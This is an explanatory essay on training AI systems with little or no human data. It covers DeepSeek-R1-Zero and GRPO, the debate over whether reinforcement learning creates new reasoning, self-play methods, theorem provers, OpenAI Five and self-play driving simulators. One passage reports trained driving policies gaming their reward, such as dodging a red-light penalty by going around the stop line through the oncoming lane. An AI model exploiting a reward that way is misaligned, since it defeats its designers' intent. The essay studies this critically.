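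People can always make a world generator richer. Production rules enriched AdA's generator and led to an agent that could discover rules by experiment, but people had to think of them. Other agents that keep improving, as in self-play, may be a more open-ended source of new challenges. But self-play made AlphaZero superb at board games without teaching it anything else, so the agents would need a world in which competition rewards many different skills.

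Agents trained in a simulator without human data can learn general ways of exploring, using objects and testing rules, which make new tasks of the same kind much easier. So far there is very little evidence that these skills help outside that simulator. XLand, AdA and Kinetix all tested their agents in the same simulator used for training. It would count against the sceptics if an agent trained in one generator did well in another that its designers hadn't had in mind.

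## Language models trained with reinforcement for reasoning

AdA learned everything from generated tasks, and its skills were limited to one simulator. Reasoning language models, by contrast, first learn from a large part of what people have written. Developers then reward them for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which greatly raises their scores. Researchers disagree about whether the reward creates new reasoning ability or brings out ability the models had already learned from human text.

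### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on R1-Zero and its successor, describes the process in unusual detail. R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. Reinforcement learning then repeated four steps:

1. The training program picks 32 problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematical problem with a known result or a programming task with tests.
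2. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, drawing every token at random according to its own probabilities. A fixed prompt asks for reasoning followed by a final answer.
3. Simple rules score the answers. A correct result earns a reward, and so does keeping to the requested format. Nothing scores the reasoning itself.
4. The program compares each answer with the others in its group. Training then makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more probable and those of worse-than-average answers less probable.

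This method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It is a form of policy gradient in which the group's average takes the place of a learned estimate of value. If the 16 rewards are r₁ to r₁₆, answer i gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its weight rises to 3.87, so a correct answer has more influence on the model's update when correct answers are rare.

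DeepSeek also subtracted a small KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Unlike AlphaStar's designers, who kept the same reference throughout, DeepSeek replaced it with the current model every 400 steps. Training could therefore move R1-Zero any distance from its base model, as long as the change was gradual.

After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although neither was part of the reward.

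DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked demonstrations because it suspected that they would limit the model. The "Zero" refers to this omission. People's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them. But the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* says that this exposure lets it produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can select the good ones. Some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may also have learned reasoning from other AI systems.

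R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese within one line of reasoning, much as Facebook's negotiating agents had drifted away from English, and it was poor at writing and general questions. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on more examples, and added rewards for helpfulness, safety and keeping to one language.

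| Test | R1-Zero | Base model trained on the readable examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Rating in programming contests (Codeforces) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |

DeepSeek added the examples because people had to be able to read the model's output. Training on them alone produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but did worse at mathematics. Later training recovered the AIME score but left the olympiad and science scores below R1-Zero's. DeepSeek also found that rewarding the model for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance. These results fit the idea that human ways of reasoning mildly handicap a machine, but R1's later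 stages changed too many things at once to prove it.

### What the base model contributes

GRPO learns from differences within a group. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they all earn the same reward for correctness, every weight is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing about the problem. So the base model's initial success rate matters a great deal. On a problem that it solves 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 contains at least one success 93% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, the figure is

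$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%$$

and about 98 groups in 100 are wasted.

A network with random weights would be far less likely than a pretrained one to produce a correct answer. If its vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and the only correct answer were ten tokens long, it would produce that answer about once in 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, attempts. R1-Zero's whole training run produced 5.3 million. Even if 10²⁰ different wordings were accepted, the odds would still be one in 10³⁰. This is the strongest case for Karpathy's view that learning from reward needs human data to get started.

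But the calculation assumes that training begins with hard problems. A designer could start with one-token answers from a tiny vocabulary and gradually lengthen them, as Straka and colleagues moved the generals apart. Nobody appears to have used such a curriculum to train a model from random weights to solve anything like competition mathematics.

The pretrained base model also has to be strong enough. DeepSeek first tried its method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they made no meaningful progress on AIME problems. *DAPO* (2025) presents an open-source training system and tests it on a 32-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That model scored 47% on AIME 2024 when trained with DeepSeek's recipe, 30% with a plain version of GRPO, and 50% with DAPO's improved version, which took half as many steps as DeepSeek's. The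 training method matters, but the best of these scores is still almost 28 points below what R1-Zero achieved from a much larger base model.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turned this dependence into a theorem. They measure how well a base model μ covers the answers that an ideal policy π* would give:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

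If the ideal policy gives a certain proof half the time and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, C is at least 500,000. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that explores by sampling from the model needs on the order of C samples, unless the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the ideal policy close to the base model. Clever exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need grading, but the model still has to generate the ungraded ones.

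The theorem covers a simplified kind of model, roughly one in which training adjusts only the last layer. Foster and colleagues also describe a way around the theorem. Under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores token by token needs good coverage only of each next token, not of the whole answer. For the ten-token answer, the ratio falls from 10⁵⁰ to at most 100,000 at each step. But the algorithm must be able to learn how promising an unfinished answer is.

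### Whether training goes beyond the base model

If a base model needs some successes before it can learn, perhaps reinforcement learning only makes those successes more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each try solves it at least once in k tries with probability

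$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on only 1% of tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If reinforcement learning taught models to solve new kinds of problem, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model however many tries both get.

Yue and colleagues found that it usually didn't. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others:

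| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much more reliable while slightly reducing the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern with other models and on programming and visual problems. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more.

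Lucky guesses could inflate such results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the problems it solved least often, and found at least one valid solution for most of them. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the programming results, because a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

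The pattern has exceptions even in their own data. On an easier set of 500 problems, all six reinforcement learning methods they compared ended slightly ahead of the base model at 256 tries. The best reached 97.4%, against 96.2% for the base model. They also found that a KL penalty, which helped AlphaStar keep a variety of strategies, made the trained model much worse at 128 tries.

For contrast, Yue and colleagues tested a small model trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. It beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed, so the small network was capable of more than reinforcement learning had brought out. They argue that the base model both helps and limits reinforcement learning. It succeeds often enough to learn from, but responses far from its usual ones are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so earlier training did not limit it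 in this way.

A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so in the strictest sense every solution is "already in the base model" and training cannot add any. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network also gave some probability to every move of a perfect game, but nobody would say that it already knew Go. Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would solve any problem given an astronomical number of tries, and they rely on the fact that their base models succeed within about a thousand. The useful question is whether reinforcement learning can enable a model to find solutions that the base model would practically never find.

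In several experiments, reinforcement learning has enabled language models to solve problems that their starting models could not. Researchers at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training on a wider mix of tasks enabled a small model to solve puzzles that its starting model failed even after many attempts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL's gains continued on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks and levelled off on others.

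*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a task designed to be unfamiliar to the model. The researchers took Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language and new puzzles for it. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed every time in 128 tries. Ordinary pass-or-fail training didn't help, as expected when no attempt earns a reward. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to pass-or-fail after about 100 steps. For another 450 steps, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then it suddenly found a method that worked and soon solved nearly all of them, including puzzles it hadn't trained on.

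People who understood the task designed the partial credit, which served the same purpose as shaped rewards in games, but no human text contained the solutions. In related tests with simulations of bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and combinations of what they had practised, but did badly on problems that needed a different kind of idea.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) show what the new ability can consist of. They trained a small language model from random weights on strings of letters, rewritten step by step according to a set of rules. For example, the rules might allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". They then gave the model long strings to reduce to a single letter, and rewarded it only when the final letter was right. The harder problems took more single steps than the model had room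 to write, so it needed shortcuts.

On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 tries. Although its training data had contained only single steps, it had begun to merge them, turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these merged rules across problems. A comparison model trained to imitate its own successful answers stopped improving early, because it also copied the invalid steps in some of those answers. GRPO discouraged such steps by comparing successes with failures on the same problem.

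Abdulsalam and colleagues found much the same when they trained an ordinary 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logical circuits. Their results suggest that reinforcement learning can both draw out existing abilities and create new ones. The model learned the single steps in pretraining, and reinforcement learning taught it to combine them into procedures that the pretrained model almost never produced. Most of the training problems were easy enough that the model could solve some from the start, which helped it learn to solve the harder ones.

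Yue and colleagues saw the range of solved problems shrink. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute this to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts on average, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1, so more practice on that problem can't extend the model's range. But the practice makes the model favour a few familiar approaches, and it then fails on other problems it could solve before.

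During training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems that it could solve became unsolvable, so the total fell. Training only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight raised its score at 256 tries above the base model's on difficult tests. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from eight wrong answers to the same problem, but this method gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, which pushes the model away from the answers it has just tried.

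Chen and colleagues combined this idea with other changes and got modest gains. Their method raised the AIME 2025 score at 256 tries from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On two larger test sets, it did little more than match the base model. All the experiments used one set of training problems and models of about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It found that reinforcement learning changes a language model's internal features very little, so the model improves mainly where those features already fit. The model can still learn new things on hard problems, but it forgets how to solve some easier ones. The gain is visible on an unfamiliar task, where the model has little to forget, but forgetting hides it in school mathematics,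 which base models have been trained on heavily. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that training changed a model's final outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a rare direct comparison between pretrained and random starting weights, rewarding networks for correctly naming handwritten digits. Networks that had first trained on labelled digits, most of them from a few common classes, covered fewer of the test images after reinforcement learning, while networks that started from random weights didn't lose coverage. The more uneven the labelled data, the longer a network took to learn the rare digits. This is a small piece of evidence for Silver and Sutton's view that earlier data can hinder later learning. But with ten digits, a random guess earns the reward one time in ten, so the random networks never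 faced the problem of rarely earning a reward, which is what makes pretraining so useful for language.

### What "zero data" methods start from

Some researchers have gone further than DeepSeek and removed human-written problems as well as human-written solutions. Their methods borrow from self-play, with one copy of a model setting problems and another trying to solve them.

*Absolute Zero*, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), trains a model on small puzzles about a Python program, its input and its output. A solver is given two of the three and has to work out the third, and its answer is checked by running the program. The setter that writes the puzzles earns more reward the more often the solver fails, but nothing if the solver always fails. Training began with a single program that returned its own input. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained about 10 points on average across programming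 and mathematics tests, and about 15 points in mathematics, even though every puzzle was about code.

That model had already learned from an enormous amount of human code and text, so it could write valid puzzles from the start of training. The gains also grew with the size of the base model, from about 6 points at 3 billion parameters to 13 at 14 billion. If self-play alone supplied the ability, a weaker starting model should have mattered less as training went on.

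*R-Zero*, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025), does the same for mathematical problems stated in words, where no program can check the answer. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct. A 4-billion-parameter base model gained about 6.5 points in mathematics. But as the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of these assumed answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R-Zero has no game rules to correct these errors, and its reward comes partly from what the model learned from people.

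Self-play SWE-RL, which researchers at Meta presented in December 2025, trains one model both to insert bugs into software and to repair them. Running the software provides a reliable check. The model's score on a standard set of real repair tasks rose by about 10 points. The method needs no human bug reports, but people wrote the software, and the model had learned to program from human code.

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as learning "from scratch" with zero data. One model, the setter, invents requests, such as booking or searching for something, along with a menu of software tools. A second model, the solver, has to call the right tool. The solver improved by 92.5% relative to its base model and outperformed models trained on human-made sets of such tasks. This is decent evidence that practice tailored to a model's weaknesses can work better than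 a fixed set of human examples. However, the setter and solver both began as the same pretrained language model, and people chose the subject areas and the numbers of tools and calls, because otherwise the setter kept repeating a few kinds of task.

All four methods remove the last and smallest portion of human data. The remaining human data still sets a limit, which *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) shows directly. Its 8-billion-parameter model prepares for one hard programming problem by inventing and solving easier, related ones. This raised the model's success rate by 35 percentage points on problems it could already solve occasionally, without any check on the target problem. The gains disappeared on problems where the base model had almost no chance of finding the answer.

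### Mathematics with and without human text

Formal mathematics is a natural place to try learning without human data. Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step, so the reward is as exact as in chess, and formal proofs don't require natural language.

AlphaProof, the DeepMind prover that Silver and Sutton cite, used human data in three ways. Its network learned first from code and mathematical text, then from human proofs written in Lean. Another language model then translated about a million human problems into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove them using a search like AlphaZero's. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Some problems took it days, during which it practised on millions of variations of the problem.

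Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, starts from random weights and only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or propositional logic. It invents statements that obey the grammar of the formal language, tries to prove them, and learns from the proofs it finds. It also learns to invent statements that it can only just prove, so its problems get harder as it improves. It can learn from a failed proof attempt too, by treating what it did derive as the goal. Over several rounds of training, it proved harder statements of its own and more of the textbook theorems and exercises reserved for testing.

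Minimo shows that a prover can start learning without human text, unlike a model that begins with random answers in English. But the theorems it reached were elementary and its network was tiny, so the gap between it and AlphaProof reflects size and computing power as well as human data. Scale might not close the gap, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but can't judge whether the statement is worth proving, and nearly all true statements are dull. AlphaProof's million problems reflect what mathematicians find worth asking. Minimo is guided only by difficulty, and difficult statements can be as pointless as easy ones.

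People chose the goal for DeepMind's AlphaTensor, so it didn't have to decide what to prove. Its task was to find ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications of single numbers. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor, described in *Nature* in 2022, treated the search as a one-player game in which each move added one multiplication to the method and took away one point, and the game ended when the method was complete. Starting from random weights, it rediscovered Strassen's method and found one with 47 multiplications that works in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1.

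AlphaTensor avoided a cold start by learning from computer-generated demonstrations as well as its own games. A program adds up a few random moves to make a puzzle, so those moves are a known solution to it. This method works wherever building a problem from its solution is easier than solving it.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, applied language models to AlphaTensor's problem of multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications. The models generate changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. The models' weights stay fixed. For 4-by-4 matrices, AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications that works for real and complex numbers, where AlphaTensor had not improved on 49. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the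 best known result in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

In matrix multiplication, AlphaTensor, which used no human data, was competitive with AlphaEvolve, and each holds a record in a different kind of arithmetic. Training on human text let AlphaEvolve work on a wider range of problems. For AlphaTensor, people had to turn one problem into a game and train a network to play it. AlphaEvolve could start on a new problem as soon as someone had written a test, because its language models could already program and had learned something about most of mathematics.

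By late 2026, systems that had learned from human text were proving major open results:

- In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.
- In the same month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.
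- In November, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.
- Also in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

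A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November as well.

These results refute the simplest version of the ceiling argument, because learning from human text did not confine the models to known theorems. Reward and search took them further, as they had taken AlphaGo Master beyond the human games it started from. Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that the new results came from experience. But human work clearly contributed too. The expert committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof, which included Michael Douglas and David Gross, complained that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it builds on.

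No system that learned without human text has proved anything comparable. But no one has published an attempt with similar resources, so it is unknown whether human text was necessary for the results achieved with it by 2026.

### Generated data in place of human text

Pretraining doesn't have to use human text, and a few projects have tried to replace some of it, most commonly with text from another language model. Microsoft, for example, trained its phi models largely on textbooks and exercises generated by OpenAI's models. This reduces the amount of text a small model needs, but the small model still depends indirectly on human data, because the model that generated its training text was itself trained on human writing.

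Data from simple programs avoids that. Yuhuai Wu, Felix Li and Percy Liang (2022) pretrained networks on tasks with meaningless symbols, then trained them on ordinary language tasks such as summarising. On average, the best set of artificial tasks gave 67% of the benefit of pretraining on natural text. A single task, deleting the repeated symbols from a list, gave 65%. Much of the benefit of pretraining for these language tasks apparently depended little on human knowledge. The networks may mostly have learned to copy, compare and keep track of items, which is close to the "cognitive core" that Karpathy would like to keep.

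Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model on nested brackets and similar artificial patterns before training it on English. It then needed about a third less training data overall to predict text as accurately as it would have without the brackets. Brackets can teach a model that something opened early in a sentence must close later, which is common in English grammar, but not what any word means, because word meanings are human conventions. Self-play can't teach such conventions either, including which side of the road people drive on.

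Reasoning in a formal language doesn't need such conventions. The letter-rewriting model of Abdulsalam and colleagues learned only from generated strings and rewards, yet it developed procedures that its pretraining data lacked. Its later success in building shortcuts depended on how often the generated strings were shortened rather than lengthened. A larger version for mathematics would need a generator whose random steps resemble useful reasoning closely enough for reinforcement learning to improve on them. So far, people have found such steps mainly in human writing.

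## The human design left in systems trained without human data

Researchers who train a system without human data still have to write a reward, provide a simulator and choose a learning rule, and each of these can contain a lot of knowledge about the task. Marcus criticized AlphaGo Zero on these grounds, even though the rules of Go fit on a page. Systems for video games, driving and robotics need much more design, and researchers have measured how much some of it contributes.

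### OpenAI Five's table of rewards

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. In a game of about 45 minutes, OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, took about 20,000 steps, usually choosing from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each one. It learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against past versions (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

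A single win or loss gives little information about which of 20,000 steps were good. The researchers therefore listed 21 events that Dota players generally consider good or bad and gave each one a weight. Some of them are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Spending a second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

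Killing an enemy also brings gold and experience, which earn separate rewards, so the kill itself has a negative weight to reduce the total reward.

Heroes grow so powerful during a game that late events would otherwise dominate training. To balance this, the researchers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the time in minutes. After half an hour, a barracks is worth 6 × 0.6³ = 1.3, well below the 5 for winning. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward, and a setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how much teammates shared:

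$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here ρ_i is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. If one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, a team spirit of 0.5 gives the first hero 6 and each teammate 1. Low values worked best at the start of training, when each hero was still learning to fight.

Unlike the safe form of shaping, this reward doesn't guarantee that the policy that earns the most reward also wins the most games. Berner and colleagues think the reward probably influenced the program's style. They wrote the table once, based on their familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes afterwards.

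A small-scale test removed every reward except the one for the final result. The agent learned much more slowly but reached 155 on a rating scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written bot about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. A lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games, so this agent beat the bot easily. The agent could therefore start learning without the other rewards, but nobody knows whether it could have reached champion level without them.

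Even Dota players that act at random probably produce results to learn from. Both teams have a constant stream of computer-controlled soldiers that march on the enemy base whatever the players do, whereas an army in StarCraft II stays at home until a player sends it out.

### What OpenAI Five never had to learn

Hand-written scripts, not the network, made some of OpenAI Five's decisions in Dota 2. They chose which items each hero bought, which abilities it improved and which items it kept at hand, and they controlled the courier that delivers purchases. In their acknowledgements, Berner and colleagues thank a writer for his Dota guides and item builds. During training, the program varied the shopping lists at random, partly by drawing on what people usually buy for each hero. This was the only data from human games that the system used, but because of it OpenAI Five did not, strictly speaking,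 train from scratch.

A scripted shopping list helps an agent in much the same way as the human build orders in AlphaStar's training, since with either one the agent doesn't have to find a useful sequence by chance. AlphaStar no longer needed the build orders in its official matches, but OpenAI Five depended on its scripts to the end.

OpenAI also restricted the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and removed a few items. In a test of early training, expanding the pool to 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%, so the hero limit may have been mostly a convenience.

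Some of the designers' other ideas helped the agents explore. A monster called Roshan kills weak heroes, so agents would have learned to avoid it before they were strong enough to beat it. The researchers gave it a random amount of health in each training game, which sometimes made it an easy target. They also added the penalty for being in the wrong place to stop agents from crowding together in one part of the map. A later experiment suggested that the penalty was hardly necessary.

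OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, with as many as 1,536 GPUs updating its network. In April 2019, it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then played 7,257 public games and won 99.4% of them. Excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned, it won 99%.

The project also depended on what the researchers learned along the way. They changed the network, the training or the game version more than twenty times, carrying over the old weights each time. They then trained a second agent from scratch using only the final setup. This took two months and about a fifth as much computation as the first run, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the original. Much of the reduction in computation came from what people had learned during the first run, which a count of training data would not include.

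### Why simulators matter so much

Valve, the maker of Dota 2, had already written the hundreds of thousands of lines of code that determine what happens after every action, so OpenAI didn't have to build a simulator. A program can practise in such a simulator as often as its owners can afford, without damaging anything real when it fails. The practice is useful only if the simulated consequences are accurate, because an agent that trains for billions of steps tends to find any error that earns it reward.

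Driving has no ready-made rulebook of this kind, so a team at Apple built a simulator called Gigaflow, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). It runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. One network controls every road user, from pedestrians to trucks. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days. It costs less than $8,000, or under $5 per million km. A thousand real cars driving 1,000 km a day would need more than four years to cover that distance, and they would crash often early in training.

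Gigaflow is fast partly because it simplifies driving. Cars are rectangles, roads are polygons, and the network receives positions and speeds instead of camera images. Making the simulator reliable still took a lot of work. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the crashes and fixed the causes. Once the cars rarely crashed, most of the remaining accidents came from software bugs or gaps in the road maps, some under a millimetre wide.

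More realistic simulators tend to be slower. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) states that no existing driving simulator combined a camera-like view with the speed that self-play needs, and proposes drawing simple scenes on the same chip that runs the policy. Conversation is harder to simulate, because a simulator good enough for learning to talk to people would have to contain something that talks as people do. So far, developers have built such systems from human text.

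### What Gigaflow's cars learned

Gigaflow trains its cars without recordings of human driving, using a reward with nine terms. Cars earn reward for reaching their destinations, keeping to their lanes and moving forward. They lose reward for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing the line at a red light and taking too long. For most of the terms, each car is given random weights and observes only its own. Some cars therefore drive cautiously, while others run red lights or occasionally drive against the traffic, and every car has to learn to drive among all of them.

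Several of these terms describe conventions. Self-play alone can't reveal which side of the road people drive on. Gigaflow's designers supplied that information without recordings of human driving, through maps that show which way each lane runs and a reward that favours following it. A car that discounts later rewards may learn to jump a long red light, so the designers let no light stay red for more than ten seconds in training.

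The team tested one trained policy on three outside benchmarks without further training:

| Test | Gigaflow | Best rival listed | How people made the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, long routes (score) | 92 | 83 | Hand-designed driver |
| nuPlan (score) | 93.8 | 92.2 | Planner with a model trained on recorded driving |
| Waymax (scenarios with a collision) | 0.43% | 4.59% | Imitation of human drivers |

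These results show that a car can drive well in such simulators without human recordings. They are weaker evidence that self-play beats learning from people, because the strongest CARLA rivals were hand-designed, the lead on nuPlan is small, and the Waymax rivals were baselines published with that simulator. All the tests took place in simulation, and the car was given the positions of other road users. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that their work leaves out most of perception and the transfer to real roads.

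In a longer test, Gigaflow's cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents, while Americans average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But the other drivers in that test were copies of the same policy, all set to drive safely, so the result is weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive among people.

Gigaflow's driving is only partly human-like. A Waymo test rates simulated road users by how well they reproduce recorded traffic. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best imitation method in the comparison and 0.72 for the real recordings. A policy that keeps every road user stationary scores 0.50, so Gigaflow closes just over half the gap between that policy and the recordings. It did worst on speed, scoring 0.26 against 0.56 for the recordings.

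### When a line is missing from the reward

A group at the University of Tartu tried to build a similar system for driving in its own city. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) report in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that their best network scored about 30 on a set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93. Their reward closely followed Gigaflow's, but their networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on different maps, for 57 or 630 simulated years of driving instead of 9,500. The reward alone therefore can't explain the gap.

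Some of the failures do come from the reward, though. The designers drew each stop line across only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, the car avoided the penalty by going around the line through the oncoming lane.

The researchers deliberately gave the simulated cars no reward for halting at stop signs, because the map they used doesn't distinguish these from the more common yield signs. The cars learned through self-play to stop when another vehicle was coming, since collisions reduced their reward, but they usually drove straight through an empty junction. Halting at an empty junction is a rule that people made, and nothing in the simulator would have led the cars to discover it.

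The group also needed to vary how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, whose cars handle differently.

### Half an hour of human driving

Recordings of human behaviour can partly replace a carefully designed reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their cars only +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained a second set of cars with a KL penalty for departing from a policy trained to imitate people on just 30 minutes of driving. The designers of Diplodocus had used the same kind of penalty in Diplomacy. Both sets of cars trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving.

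In tests among replays of human drivers, cars trained without the penalty caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios, and cars trained with it in 0.7%. In a closely related comparison, the penalty also made crashes milder, reducing the share with a speed change above 15 mph from 23.3% to 2.0%. The cars trained without human data mostly drove too fast, finishing in 38 steps on average instead of 64. However, cars trained with the penalty left the road slightly more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%.

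Using 30 hours of recordings instead of 30 minutes hardly changed the rate of at-fault collisions. An imitation method trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios, more than twice the rate for self-play with 30 minutes of recordings. So self-play could teach the cars to drive, and the recordings steered them toward one of the many ways of driving that would have earned the reward.

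Cornelisse and colleagues present this as a replacement for reward engineering, pointing out that Gigaflow needed nine tuned reward terms. But they didn't train with Gigaflow's full reward in the same setup, so they haven't shown which approach works better. The replayed drivers also don't react to the car. Even the cars trained without the imitator started from positions and destinations taken from recorded traffic, which is a smaller use of human data.

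### Robots in the real world

A drone can get years of practice in a few hours of simulation, but what it learns must also work in real flight. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone built at the University of Zurich with two researchers from Intel and trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning. A simulator doesn't fully capture the air around a fast drone or the errors in its sensors, so the team used measurements from the physical world to train models that corrected the simulator's predictions.

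Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots, according to Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game*. Its fastest lap was half a second better than the best human lap. But people adapted better to new conditions, and NEDO, a Japanese technology agency, notes that Swift could not handle conditions such as an overly bright room.

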